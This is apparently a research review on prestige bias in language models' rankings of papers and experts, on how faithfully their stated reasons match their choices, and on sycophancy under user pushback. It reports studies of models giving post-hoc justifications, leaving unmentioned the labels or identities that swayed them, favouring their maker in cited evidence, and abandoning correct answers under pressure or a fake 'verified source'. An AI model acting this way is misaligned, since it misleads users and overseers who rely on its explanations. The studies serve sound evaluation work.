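To estimate the weights, Jinadu and colleagues ran a separate experiment on five topics. They showed a model ten entries with the same title and abstract but different labels, and asked it to recommend one. They then used logistic regression to estimate how each label changes the odds that the model picks an entry, holding the other labels constant. The weights combine these estimates with a measure of how much each label helps predict the model's pick.

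The weights show each label's share of the labels' total influence, which was small. A venue one standard deviation better would raise a 10% chance of being picked to only about 12%. All five labels together predicted the picks only slightly better than a statistical model without them (a McFadden R² of 0.033, where 0 means no improvement). This is surprising, since the entries differed only in their labels and their position in the list. The language models may have chosen largely by position or at random. A better university made a pick slightly less likely, but the method of calculating weights turned this effect into a small positive number.

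This experiment tested only Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The order of the labels was the same for all three, but nobody has estimated the weights for the commercial models, which behaved quite differently when the labels were swapped. Models are also rarely given ten identical abstracts under different names, and they may use labels differently when the papers differ.

Most of the apparent conflict comes from differences in the information given to the models. In Howell and colleagues' audit, the only cues besides the university were the gender and ethnicity that a name suggested, so "dominant" means that the university mattered more than gender or ethnicity. A manuscript under review has no venue or citation count yet. In Jinadu and colleagues' experiment, the university was one of five signs of standing.

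Evidence from other audits fits this explanation. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also told models that an author had either 100 publications at top venues or none. Three of the models favoured the author with 100 publications in more than 40% of comparisons of accepted papers, much more often than they favoured a stronger university. A senior researcher also got higher ratings than an undergraduate more often than the reverse. The university seems to matter less when a model has information about an author's own record.

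The task matters as well. Four of the studies tested GPT-4o mini, which makes them easier to compare.

| Study | Task | Label changed | Result for GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jinadu and colleagues | Pick one of ten papers | All labels swapped | 37.6% of picks changed |
| Howell and colleagues | Score a paper from 1 to 100 | University | Scores 0.6% to 1.0% lower for less prestigious universities |
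| Macharla Vasu and colleagues | Rate a paper from 1 to 10 | University, with matching name | Stronger university ahead in 15% of comparisons, weaker in 6% to 7% |
| *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* | Score a person from 0 to 10 | Journal | 1.32 points higher for *Nature* |
| | | University | 0.10 points higher for MIT, not statistically significant |

The same model changed more than a third of its picks in one study and moved its scores by 1% or less in another. Some of the changed picks were random, and the first study swapped every label at once, which is a stronger treatment than changing the university. Choosing between papers can also magnify a small preference. If two papers would score 80.4 and 80.0, a half-point penalty barely changes the first paper's score but puts the second paper ahead. A ranking of experts consists entirely of such comparisons,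 so a label that barely affects scores could still reorder people with similar scores.

### From papers to people

*Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* describes the test closest to ranking people. Four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) scored invented candidates for scholarships, research jobs, business loans, health research grants and development projects. The candidates' credentials differed only in the labels under test.

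An association with MIT instead of the University of Guayaquil, in Ecuador, raised the average score by 0.30 points out of 10. Another experiment separated prestige from nationality by adding a prestigious Mexican university and a little-known American one. Prestige raised the average score by 0.19 points, and a university in a richer country raised it by 0.13. These effects are small, but they also appeared in loan applications, where a university's prestige seems a poor basis for a decision.

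Journals had a much larger effect than universities. A candidate who had published in *Nature* scored 1.94 points more than one who had published in *Neutrosophic Computing and Machine Learning*, a small open-access journal. In the same experiment, replacing Guayaquil with MIT added only 0.34 points. The journal effect was 5.7 times as large, but that ratio depends heavily on the choice of journals. Few pairs of journals differ more in prestige, and one of the two researchers edits the smaller journal. A comparison between *Nature* and a respectable specialist journal would probably have produced a smaller gap.

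The journal effect is also less clearly a fault. In an experiment, printing a better journal's name above an abstract doesn't change the work, but a *Nature* paper on a CV is part of the candidate's record and means that demanding reviewers accepted the work. A model can therefore reasonably score two candidates differently if only one has such a paper, though this doesn't show that a difference of 1.94 points is reasonable.

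More encouragingly, the university mattered less when the candidate had a paper in *Nature*. MIT was worth 0.53 points more than Guayaquil among candidates who had published in the minor journal, but only 0.15 points more among those published in *Nature*. A careful judge would also rely less on the university when there was stronger evidence about the person. However, the MIT candidates with a *Nature* paper already scored close to 8, so the gap may be smaller simply because the models rarely give scores much higher than that.

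Howell and colleagues provide some evidence of how models describe a person when given little information. They had another OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-nano, write 8,000 CVs, each from only a name, a field and one of their four universities. After adjustment for field, gender and ethnicity, the CVs of researchers at the less prestigious universities listed about 37% as many publications and 26% as many citations as those of researchers at Harvard and Stanford. They were also much less likely to list tenure, although tenure is actually more common at less research-intensive institutions.

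Researchers at Harvard and Stanford probably publish more on average, so the gap in publications may be partly accurate. The CVs show how much a model can infer about a person from a university's name, though they can't explain GPT-4o mini's paper scores, because a different model wrote the CVs. If a model fills in missing information about a scientist in a similar way, the university could affect a ranking of people more than it affects the score of a paper that the model can read.

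The audits of papers therefore make it likely that prestige affects how a model ranks experts when a user supplies the candidates along with their universities and publications. They can't show how large the effect is when a model names people from memory.

A closer test would give a model ten short descriptions of researchers' main results, with their universities, and ask it to rank the researchers by expertise. Experimenters would run each prompt many times, with the universities unchanged and with them swapped. Comparing the two sets of rankings would show how much the universities affect the order, and the unchanged prompts would show how much it varies between identical runs.

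## Whether the stated reasons match what drives the ranking

If a model ranks people partly by their universities, a user could notice this in its stated reasons and give the ranking less weight, but only if those reasons are the ones that produced the ranking.

Justifying a ranking "from first principles" means starting from what expertise in the field consists of, deriving criteria from that, and applying them to each candidate. For earthquake experts, this might mean starting from the aim of forecasting earthquakes, inferring that forecasts tested against later earthquakes matter most, and comparing the candidates' records. The ranking should depend on this reasoning, so a different principle or different facts about the candidates could change it.

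A model can write such an argument without having used it. It produces text one piece at a time, each based on what came before. If the names come first and the explanation last, as in the physics prompts that Barolo and colleagues used, the written explanation can't have influenced the list and only has to fit it. Asking for the criteria first may help less than expected. The word "seismology" may already make certain names likely, and a famous person usually does well on some respectable criterion, such as originality for one great discovery or breadth for 400 papers.

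Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, observed models choosing a rule to fit a result. They asked models to pick at random between two leisure activities and gave them a tool that returns the current time to the microsecond. A fair method is to fix a rule first, such as taking the first activity if the last digit is even, but GPT-5.5 often settled on a rule only after it had the number. The correlation between its stated liking for an activity and how often it picked that activity was 0.53, compared with 0.14 with a simulated coin, which leaves less room to invent a rule. A model that writes its ranking criteria after seeing the candidates' names could likewise choose criteria to fit the result.

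The evidence a model cites can also change to suit a conclusion. In another of Betley and colleagues' tests, a user with an interesting job had been offered a better-paid but duller one, and asked only for research papers on how much interesting work matters. One relevant paper argues that employees can reshape a job to make it more meaningful, which makes the duller job look better. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. A reader who looked up the paper would find it real and relevant, but could not tell that the company's name had affected whether it was cited. The model did mention a possible conflict of interest in more than half of its answers about an Anthropic offer, but most of the other models did so in less than 1%.

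### The closest controlled tests

There seems to be no published controlled study in which researchers asked models to rank people or institutions from first principles and checked whether those principles produced the order. A user's account of one persuasive or suspicious answer cannot settle the question, because it doesn't show what the model would have written if the facts about a candidate had been different.

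The closest test used choices simpler than ranking experts. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, gave models pairs of drugs, policies or software products, with each option rated low, medium or high on four attributes. For drugs, these were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The model had to choose the option with the better five-year outcome and name the attribute that mattered most. Freedman and Toni used its choices on 400 problems to estimate how much weight it gave each attribute. They then used those weights to predict its choices on 100 new problems and to work out which attribute should have mattered most in each.

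The weights predicted 80.4% of the new choices, but the attribute a model named matched the one implied by its weights only 61.0% of the time.

The 61.0% probably understates how well the stated reasons fit the weights. When the weights predict the wrong option, the attribute they pick out favours the option the model rejected, so the model is unlikely to name it. If none of those cases matched, the reasons matched in about 76% (61.0/80.4) of the others. But a match is fairly easy to get by chance, because every problem involved a trade-off. The chosen option was better on at most three attributes, so a random guess among those would be right at least a third of the time.

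Reasoning before answering brought the stated and implied attributes closer together in three of the four model families. The next table averages the results for drugs, policies and software.

| Model | Match without reasoning | Match with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 69.5% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.3% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 47.8% | 63.5% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 56.3% | 43.6% |

The exception, Ministral, used a separately trained model for reasoning. The weights predicted only about 65% of that model's choices, which probably explains much of the drop.

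Training is unlikely to discourage a model from giving any of these attributes, such as a drug's safety, as a reason, but many people would object if a model said it had ranked someone by their university. If training has taught models to avoid such objections, the reasons they give for ranking people could be less accurate than the reasons they give for choosing drugs.

A model could also score well on this test by naming whatever most people would consider important. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) ruled that out by training GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on choices made by 100 imaginary characters, each assigned random weights for five attributes. Because the weights were random, the models could not guess them from common sense. Macbeth, for example, was choosing a flat and was as likely to be assigned a preference for low ceilings as for high ones. The training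 examples included the choices but not the weights. The researchers then had each model make new choices for the characters and, in separate conversations, report how heavily it was weighting each attribute.

The weights the models reported correlated with the weights implied by their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Without the extra training, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01. So models can report something about how they choose, even when they can't infer it from common sense or from their earlier answers. Training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to about 0.75. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew the correct weights and could train the models to report them, whereas nobody knows the correct weights for how a model treats prestige.

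Differences between what models report and what they choose may be systematic. Language models, like people, can appear more admirable in a questionnaire than in practice. For example, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the weights on a partner's payoff and on the environment were higher when estimated from standard preference questionnaires than when inferred from the models' choices in strategic games.

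Models can rate human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms and still bet on the algorithms. Bo, Mok and Anderson, in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, asked eight models from 2024 or earlier to rate their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm on 27 tasks. All eight gave the human higher ratings on average, by 5 to 31 points out of 100. The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions by each and asked them to bet $100 on the better predictor. One predictor had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the human was the more accurate one in half of the trials. Yet when the task was to predict students' performance, the models bet on the algorithm about 70% of the time.

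The two questions differ, since only the second included a track record. Even so, the models' ratings showed more trust in the human, while their bets favoured the alternative.

### The say-do gap

Jinadu and colleagues measured both what models wrote about prestige and how much prestige affected their choices. In their audit of paper recommendations, each model had to justify its pick in two or three sentences, and a program searched these for words related to prestige. They compared a neutral prompt with two that told the models to ignore prestige. The milder one told them to ignore author fame, institutions, h-indices and citation counts. The stronger one added venues to this list and told the models to judge only by the abstract.

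| Instruction | Justifications that mention prestige | Picks that changed after the labels were swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 31.6% | 44.2% |
| Mild | 13.4% | 41.9% |
| Strong | 7.6% | 31.4% |

The strong instruction lowered mentions by 24.0 percentage points and changed picks by 12.9 points. Jinadu and colleagues call the 11.1-point difference a "say-do gap". Someone who checked only the justifications would conclude that the instruction had almost solved the problem.

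The wording of the prompts explains part of the gap. The mild instruction also told models to focus their justification "only on technical merit", and the strong one told them to base it "exclusively on the research content". A model that followed these instructions would stop mentioning prestige however it had made its choice, so the fall in mentions is poor evidence about how models choose. The result matters for first-principles requests for the same reason, since they also specify what an acceptable justification looks like and a model can comply by changing only the justification.

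Random variation makes the gap look larger than it is, because some picks would have changed even with the same labels, and no instruction to ignore prestige can remove those changes. When the researchers inflated some labels instead of swapping them, 21.8% of picks changed under the neutral prompt. If inflation had no effect, those changes were all random, and random variation would account for 21.8 of the 44.2 points. The swapped labels would then account for the other 22.4 points. Even an instruction that removed their whole effect would lower changed picks by only 22.4 points, which is less than the fall in mentions, so a gap would still appear.

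Comparing proportions is fairer. Mentions fell by 76% (24.0/31.6) and changed picks by 29%, a gap of 47 points. But some picks also changed after inflation, 21.8% with the neutral prompt and 21.0% with the strong one. Subtracting these changes leaves a swap effect of 22.4 points with the neutral prompt and 10.4 with the strong one, a fall of 54%, which narrows the gap to 22 points. About 27 of the original 44.2 points would have to be random to close the gap completely, which is more than the total share of picks that changed after inflation. The gap between stated reasons and picks is therefore probably real, but if most of the changes after inflation were random, it is less than half as large as the raw proportions suggest.

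The word search may also have counted words that didn't refer to prestige. "Impact" and similar words made up 28% of the mentions it found, and words such as "recent" another 14%. Fewer than 3% of mentions concerned the venue, although it had more influence than any other label in the researchers' separate experiment on three small models. How often a model mentioned prestige was also a poor guide to how much the labels affected its picks. Claude-sonnet-4-6 mentioned prestige in 17.5% of justifications and gpt-5.4 in 8.3%, but swapping the labels changed similar shares of their picks.

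The three frontier models unexpectedly changed more of their picks under the mild instruction. The share of changed picks rose from 21.2% to 26.0% for gpt-5.4, from 27.6% to 32.0% for gemini-3-flash-preview and from 26.4% to 28.8% for claude-sonnet-4-6. None of these increases is statistically significant alone. Pooled across the three models, the increase is 3.9 points (p = .02), or about 29 extra changes in 750 comparisons. This is modest evidence, given how many statistical comparisons the study made.

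If the increase is real, it may have occurred because the mild instruction left out venues. A model could follow the instruction and still rely on venues, perhaps more heavily once it had set citations and h-indices aside. The instruction might also have made the picks more random. Adding venues to the mild instruction and running every prompt several times would help to separate these explanations. The strong instruction, which did mention venues, lowered the share of changed picks for all eight models.

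### Influences that go unmentioned

Reasoning models show their intermediate steps, but those steps can leave out what influenced the answer. Researchers often test for this by asking a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer and its reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning has left out what changed the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a typical failure, in which a misleading hint changes the answer while the written reasoning stays almost the same. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which reasoning models used a hint while denying that the question contained one.

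Reasoning seems to help. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were much more likely than other models to acknowledge such influences. But recent models often ignore hints, as Betley and colleagues point out. This has made hints a less useful test, because a model that ignores a hint has no influence to acknowledge.

Betley and colleagues ran a test that is close to an audit of prestige labels. They gave two coding agents, Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.4), a file of questions with four answers each, and asked them to pick the best answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written all the answers, but the researchers attributed them at random to four different models. Both agents favoured answers labelled with the names of more capable models. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code chose answers labelled Claude 3 Opus 37% of the time, when it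 would have chosen them 25% of the time if the labels had no effect. Each agent did the task 500 times and never told the user that the labels might have influenced its choices. The researchers checked only the text meant for the user, so the agents' reasoning could have mentioned the labels.

Telling the agents to load only the columns suitable for a "fair, objective assessment" removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. Telling them to load only the questions and answers removed it in both. The second instruction worked by keeping the agents from seeing the labels, so they didn't have to disregard them.

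Fame can also affect a model's judgement when the famous person is the user. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models the identities of 280 users, including 70 well-known people in AI and 70 members of the general public. The user's identity was irrelevant to the tasks. For the well-known AI figures, Claude graded other assistants' answers 0.11 points lower out of 10 on average and reported 1.4 percentage points less confidence that it would act as it had said. The drop in confidence reached 5.0 points for Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic.

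The models explicitly mentioned recognising the user in their reasoning in only 118 of 14,066 trials (0.84%). This count may be too low, because only summaries of the reasoning were available for the Claude Sonnet models in this part of the study. In a comparison across 24 models, however, the most recent Claude and GPT models mentioned the user's identity in under 3% of their reasoning, while the older GLM-4.6 did so in 64%.

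The study shows that a recognised name can shift a judgement on an unrelated matter without appearing in the model's reasoning. It doesn't show that models rank famous researchers higher, because the researchers were users, not candidates, and their presence made the grades slightly harsher. When a model ranks people, their names will appear in the reasoning, but the effect of their fame could still go unmentioned.

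Betley and colleagues suggest that a model may claim to be impartial because it has no reliable access to its own biases, so an omission like this is not necessarily concealment. Someone relying on the explanation is misled in much the same way in either case.

### Preferences among prominent people

Models also produce consistent preferences between people when researchers force them to choose, and these preferences could affect how they rank experts. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* ranks prominent people by the choices of six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The centre presents every pair of people in both orders and asks each model which person it would rather work for and support, whose growing influence it would welcome more, whom it trusts more to do the right thing, and whom it cares about more. The model gives a brief reason before each choice. The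 centre then uses the Bradley–Terry statistical model to turn the choices into a ranking.

None of the four questions is about knowledge. Someone could reasonably prefer the influence of a well-meaning but mediocre scientist to that of a brilliant but reckless one, so a high place on the dashboard is not evidence of expertise. The method also produces a ranking even if the model's preferences are slight, because the model has to choose.

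Whether such preferences affect other answers seems to depend on the task. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, had five frontier models choose between 72 donation recipients, then asked them in separate conversations for help with other tasks. The models' preferences almost perfectly predicted which of two recipients they would advise a user to support, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This result is less surprising because choosing a recipient and recommending one are such similar tasks, and the request for advice acknowledged that the decision was subjective.

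The models' preferences had little effect on how well they did tasks with a correct answer. The researchers gave the models a reading test and told them that correct answers would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse and two showed no clear difference. Where there was an effect, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the most and least preferred recipients. The researchers found no effect on harder tasks that required tools, but they ran too few trials to detect a small one.

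A ranking of experts is more like the request for advice, because there is no answer key and a model can defend many orders. A preference can therefore affect the result more easily, though nobody has shown that it does. Researchers could check by asking the dashboard's models to compare the expertise of scientists whom specialists have already ranked. If a model placed the people it preferred higher than the specialists did, while giving only reasons about their work, its preferences would be a plausible cause.

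Slama and colleagues also found that a model's stated reasons could vary with its preferences. Models sometimes declined to give donation advice. Three of them said the choice was a personal one in 51% to 61% of refusals for the quarter of recipients they preferred least, and in 96% to 99% of refusals for the quarter they preferred most. Differences between the recipients might justify some of this, but a reader of any one refusal would not learn that the explanation depended so much on the recipient.

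### Comparing stated weights with implied ones

Researchers could test a model's first-principles reasons directly by supplying the candidates. They would ask the model for its criteria and weights before giving it any names. In new conversations, they would then give it short dossiers on invented researchers, change one detail at a time, and infer from its choices how much each detail counted. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) used a similar method to estimate the weights behind Gemini 2.0's scores for job candidates, and found that a candidate's reputation on the hiring platform was an important attribute.

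Suppose a model says it will judge battery chemists by the originality of their main result (50%), how often other laboratories have confirmed it (30%) and the range of problems they have worked on (20%), with no weight given to their university. Researchers write two dossiers, A and B, so evenly matched that the model picks each 50 times in 100 runs, with the order reversed in half the runs. They then improve one detail in A, run the comparison another 100 times, restore the original and repeat the process with the next detail.

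| Change to A's dossier | Stated weight | Times A is chosen | Logarithm of the odds | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More original result | 50% | 80 | 1.39 | 40% |
| More confirmations | 30% | 70 | 0.85 | 24% |
| Wider range of problems | 20% | 60 | 0.41 | 12% |
| More famous university | 0% | 70 | 0.85 | 24% |

The odds are the number of times the model chooses A divided by the number of times it chooses B. A more original result raises them from 1 to 80/20, or 4, which has a natural logarithm of 1.39. Logarithms are useful here because the effects of separate changes add up on a logarithmic scale in the kind of statistical model that Freedman and Toni used. Each implied weight is that row's share of the total.

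In this example, the model's explanation is partly right. Without the university, the implied weights would be 53%, 32% and 15%, close to the stated ones. But the university accounts for about a quarter of the total weight, as much as independent confirmation, and the explanation omits it.

The comparison is fair only if the stated and implied weights refer to the same changes. A stated weight of 50% for originality doesn't show how much a particular improvement in originality is worth compared with a move from an unknown university to a famous one. The researchers should therefore describe each change in advance and ask the model how much it would matter. They would also need more than 100 runs and many pairs of dossiers. With 70 choices out of 100, chance alone means the university's implied weight could be between about a seventh and a third, even if the other effects are known exactly.

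Prestige could also influence how the model applies a criterion. Suppose it gives a result 7 out of 10 for originality when the researcher is at a little-known university, and 8 when the same result comes from a famous one. If originality has a weight of 50%, the famous university adds half a point to the total, even though the model has followed its stated weights exactly. To detect this, the researchers would need to ask for a score on each criterion and check whether those scores change with the university.

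When a model names experts from memory rather than from supplied dossiers, a user can test its stated reasons by changing the ranking criterion. They could ask in one conversation for the leading earthquake experts judged by the accuracy of their forecasts, and in another for those judged by the quality of their field measurements. Some people may deserve a place on both lists. But if the model keeps giving the same five names in the same order, with a new justification each time, the stated criteria probably don't determine the ranking.

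## How pushback in conversation changes a ranking

Suppose a user asks a model to rank the five leading researchers on coral bleaching by the quality of their work, then responds to the list with "You are just naming famous people." The user has given no facts about any researcher, but the model apologises, drops the two best-known names, adds two less familiar ones and explains why the new list is better.

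There are three possible explanations when a model changes its ranking after pushback. Its answers may vary so much that it would have produced a different list without the pushback. The pushback may have led it to correct for its reliance on fame and list better candidates. Or it may have moved towards the user's view because the user holds it, which is sycophancy. The apology and the new list could look the same in all three cases.

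A complaint can also clarify the request. If the user had asked only for "leading" researchers, the complaint would show that they didn't mean the most eminent ones, and the model should change its list. In this example the user had already asked for a ranking by quality of work, so the complaint adds very little information.

### Separating the three explanations

An experimenter can distinguish between these explanations by giving the model different follow-ups to the same list, each in its own copy of the conversation. This is easiest with a fixed set of candidates, because the experimenter can then compare the whole lists using Kendall's tau.

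The results below are invented. The candidates are A to E, from most to least famous, and the model's first ranking is B, A, D, C, E. That ranking has a tau of 0.6 with the order of fame.

| Follow-up | New ranking | Tau with first ranking | Tau with order of fame |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (same question in a new conversation) | B, A, C, D, E | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| "Please check your ranking." | B, D, A, C, E | 0.8 | 0.4 |
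| "You are just naming famous people." | D, B, E, C, A | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| "You are ignoring the most eminent people." | A, B, C, D, E | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The rerun shows how much the ranking varies by chance, and the neutral request shows how much it changes when the model is simply asked to reconsider. Each reverses one of the ten pairs. The complaint about famous people reverses five, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference, provided that averages over many runs are similar.

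Making the opposite complaint helps distinguish reconsideration from sycophancy. The evidence about the candidates is the same in both conversations, so a model that re-examined it should reach roughly the same ranking each time. Here the ranking favours famous candidates less after one complaint and more after the other.

A model might still treat each complaint as a new instruction about how much fame should count. To avoid this, the experimenter could use "C's work is better than A's" and "A's work is better than C's", which are claims about the candidates and do not change the criterion.

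Even a neutral request to check an answer may hint that something is wrong with it. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, use a stricter control. They replay a conversation twice, once with the user's pushback and once with that line deleted, and keep everything else identical, including the final request to answer again. The difference between the two runs is the effect of the pushback.

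Simpler measures don't work well for rankings. *BASIL* (2025) points out that a count of changed answers can include rational responses to new evidence, and that a count of newly wrong answers requires knowing the correct answers.

### Rankings under challenge

No published experiment seems to apply these controls to a model's ranking of people or institutions over several turns. The closest one ranks AI systems. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini choose the better of two answers to each of 100 prompts. They then challenged the choices by expressing doubt, citing experts who disagreed, or arguing for one of the answers. They used the choices to build Bradley–Terry rankings of the systems that had written the answers.

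Repeating the question changed 2 of 200 choices, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. Challenges changed far more choices. In one version of the test, the challenge always favoured the answer the model had rejected. In the other, the experimenters picked the favoured answer regardless of which one the model had chosen.

| | Challenge always favours the rejected answer | Favoured answer picked independently |
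|---|---|---|
| Choices that changed | 49% | 19.4% |
| Choices that changed after an appeal to experts | 74% | 31.7% |
| Tau between rankings before and after | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The models were only somewhat more likely to give up bad choices than good ones. When the challenge favoured the answer they had rejected, they reversed 54% of the choices that human judges disagreed with and 45% of those the judges agreed with. Most of the initial choices were good, so 64% of the reversals made the choice worse.

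If the neutral request again changed nothing, about 9% of choices in the independent version moved towards the answer the challenge favoured and about 11% moved away from it. A model that simply agreed with the challenger wouldn't move away from the favoured answer, so this one may have taken any challenge as a sign that it had chosen wrongly. About half of these challenges should have favoured the answer the model had rejected. At the 49% rate, they would have moved roughly 24% of all choices towards that answer, rather than 9%. The two versions' results are hard to reconcile, so the 49% may depend on details of the wording.

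The tau of 1.00 shows that a ranking built from many comparisons can stay the same despite a good number of reversals if they go in both directions, because they average out. A list that a model writes in one go doesn't have this averaging. The tau of 1.00 covers six systems, and the tau of 0.50 covers eight entries, two of which had no identified author.

Rewording a question also moves such rankings very little. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports a test in which Llama 3.3 70B compared 15 countries in pairs. A new wording moved each country by an average of 0.36 places, and placing the question in a different setting, such as a news service, moved them by 1.03. If a single complaint moved someone from first place to fifth, ordinary sensitivity to wording probably wouldn't explain it.

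One small, informal pilot, posted on LessWrong by Corbinuw, a machinist with no research background, did look at judgements of a person. He gave Grok, ChatGPT and Claude two long dialogues and asked them to assess the user, wording the request ten different ways and using a new session each time. Grok scored one user 9.5 out of 10 when asked to grade like a teacher and 4 when asked to be as critical as possible. The wording accounted for 71% to 95% of the variation in the models' scores, compared with 33% and 56% for two human raters.

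Nobody pushed back in these sessions, so sycophancy under pressure can't explain the differences. However, asking a model to be harsh amounts to asking for a lower score, and ten scores per model and dialogue are too few for precise percentages. At most, the pilot suggests that a model's assessment of a person may be unstable even before a user pushes back.

### Disputing a ranking and proposing another

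Users can dispute a list without suggesting a replacement, as in the opening example, or state an opinion, such as "Ruiz should be first." Huang and Zhang's experiment suggests that a model's resistance to one kind of pushback barely predicts its resistance to the other.

Researchers asked commercial models whether the narrator's action in each of 240 short stories was wrong or acceptable, then added a line of pushback. Some lines gave the opposite verdict as the user's opinion, and others disputed the answer without giving a verdict. Across ten models, different wordings of an opinion had similar effects (average correlation 0.82), as did different wordings of a dispute (0.88). The effects of opinions and disputes were almost uncorrelated with each other (−0.01).

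After a fairly confident opinion, for example, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in the control, but the increase was only 5 points after a mild dispute. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increase was 13 points after the opinion and 22 after the dispute. The two kinds of pushback gave more consistent results when models had to answer yes or no, partly because pressure made them answer "no" more often.

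When a model judges a story, only two verdicts are possible, so disputing one points to the other. But five experts can be ranked in 120 orders, so a model that gives in to the objection "you are just naming famous people" has to work out a new order itself. The change could easily look like independent thought.

Including a rationale with the verdict in the first answer reduced the opinion's effect on the models by only about 3 points on average. Filler text of the same length, with claims of careful thought but no argument, produced much of the same reduction. A ranking justified from first principles may therefore be nearly as easy to overturn as a bare list.

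Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, where a change of answer can be right or wrong. When given a fairly confident opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 points, mostly because it redid the calculation. Haiku 4.5 changed right answers more often than wrong ones, by about 17 points, and usually showed no working. An overall rate of changed answers would not show this difference.

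The way an opinion is presented also affects how often models adopt it. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) tested five models on questions about images, including clock faces, pathology slides and mathematical figures. For the questions each model had answered correctly, they then asserted a wrong answer in one of five ways, either alongside the question in a new conversation or as a reply to the model's answer. The table shows how often the models adopted the wrong answer, averaged across the five models.

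| How the user put the wrong answer | With the question | After the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 57.9% | 51.7% |
| Claim of authority | 45.1% | 34.8% |
| Claim that others agree | 39.8% | 41.3% |
| Stated belief | 30.2% | 32.6% |
| Strong conviction | 24.0% | 23.8% |

A plain statement swayed the models most, and an expression of strong conviction swayed them least. Perhaps models treat a plain statement as part of the problem they were given, whereas "I am convinced" marks it as somebody's opinion. Claims of authority had more effect than social pressure when they came with the question, but less once the model had answered. These are averages, and the models differed widely. A claim of authority made after the model had answered swayed Mistral Small 4 in 57% of cases and Grok 4.2 in 1%.

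### Answers attributed to experts

A user may also report someone else's opinion, for example that a specialist in the field would put Ruiz first. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) tested whether attributing an answer to experts changes a model's own answer. It gave four models, none of them current, 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three collections. The prompt said that one, three, five or nine sources had all given the same answer, and described them as friends, domain experts or other language models. That answer was right about half the time for each type of source.

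The next table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when nine others had supposedly given it.

| Type of question | Nine experts | Nine language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Nine friends had about the same effect as nine language models. Some of these errors would have happened anyway, since the models got 10% to 12% of the reading questions wrong without any outside answer. But the expert label clearly had its own effect.

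Bajaj and Tiganj also paired one human expert with one language model that gave the opposite answer. The tested models changed their original answer in 7% to 13% of cases, but when they did, they sided with the expert 81% to 95% of the time.

Following the experts may have been reasonable. Agreement among nine specialists is usually good evidence, at least if they reached their views independently, and no single prompt showed that these specialists were right only half the time. But models don't always favour human experts. In the betting test by Bo and colleagues, they bet on the algorithm more often than on the human expert.

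A label such as "verified" can have more effect than a user's own claim to expertise. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) added a note to trivia questions that attributed a wrong answer to "the verified source". The note overturned 45% to 88% of correct answers in seven of eight models, all except Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the models switched to the wrong answer less often when it was suggested by a user who claimed to be a domain expert.

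Kumar and Chopra then took three downloadable models and removed the patterns of internal activity linked to each kind of message. Removing the pattern linked to sources cut agreement with a wrong source by 64 to 78 percentage points, while removing the pattern linked to users cut it by at most 11. A model trained not to defer to users might therefore still rearrange its list of experts to match a pasted league table labelled as verified.

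### Why a ranking may be easier to move than a fact

In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) measured how much the type of question matters. They asked eight models 200 questions, then had a scripted user push a particular answer for three more turns. They left out conversations in which the model had already endorsed that answer.

| What the user pushed | Conversations in which the model ended up endorsing it |
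|---|---|
| A false answer to a simple factual question | 1.3% |
| A wrong answer to a puzzle that one clue refutes | 6.4% |
| A wrong answer to a puzzle that takes at least four clues to refute | 29.7% |
| An exact figure for something unknowable | 8.0% |
| One side of a contested policy | 13.1% |
| A personal choice | 77.0% |

The type of question explained far more of the variation than the model did, and the style of pressure explained almost none. Emotional appeals and bad arguments were slightly less effective than plain repetition. 84% of the final concessions first appeared right after the first pushback.

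Models gave way much less often when they could check the user's claim. On the harder puzzles, they gave way in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they couldn't solve and 3.5% of those about puzzles they could. Two models took the test again at their maximum reasoning settings, and they solved nearly all of the puzzles and never gave way.

Models are also more likely to change an answer when they are uncertain about it. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked seven models each multiple-choice question 50 or 100 times, then suggested a new, wrong option. On economics questions, the models switched to it 10.1% of the time if their answers had all been the same, and 37.6% of the time if their answers had varied.

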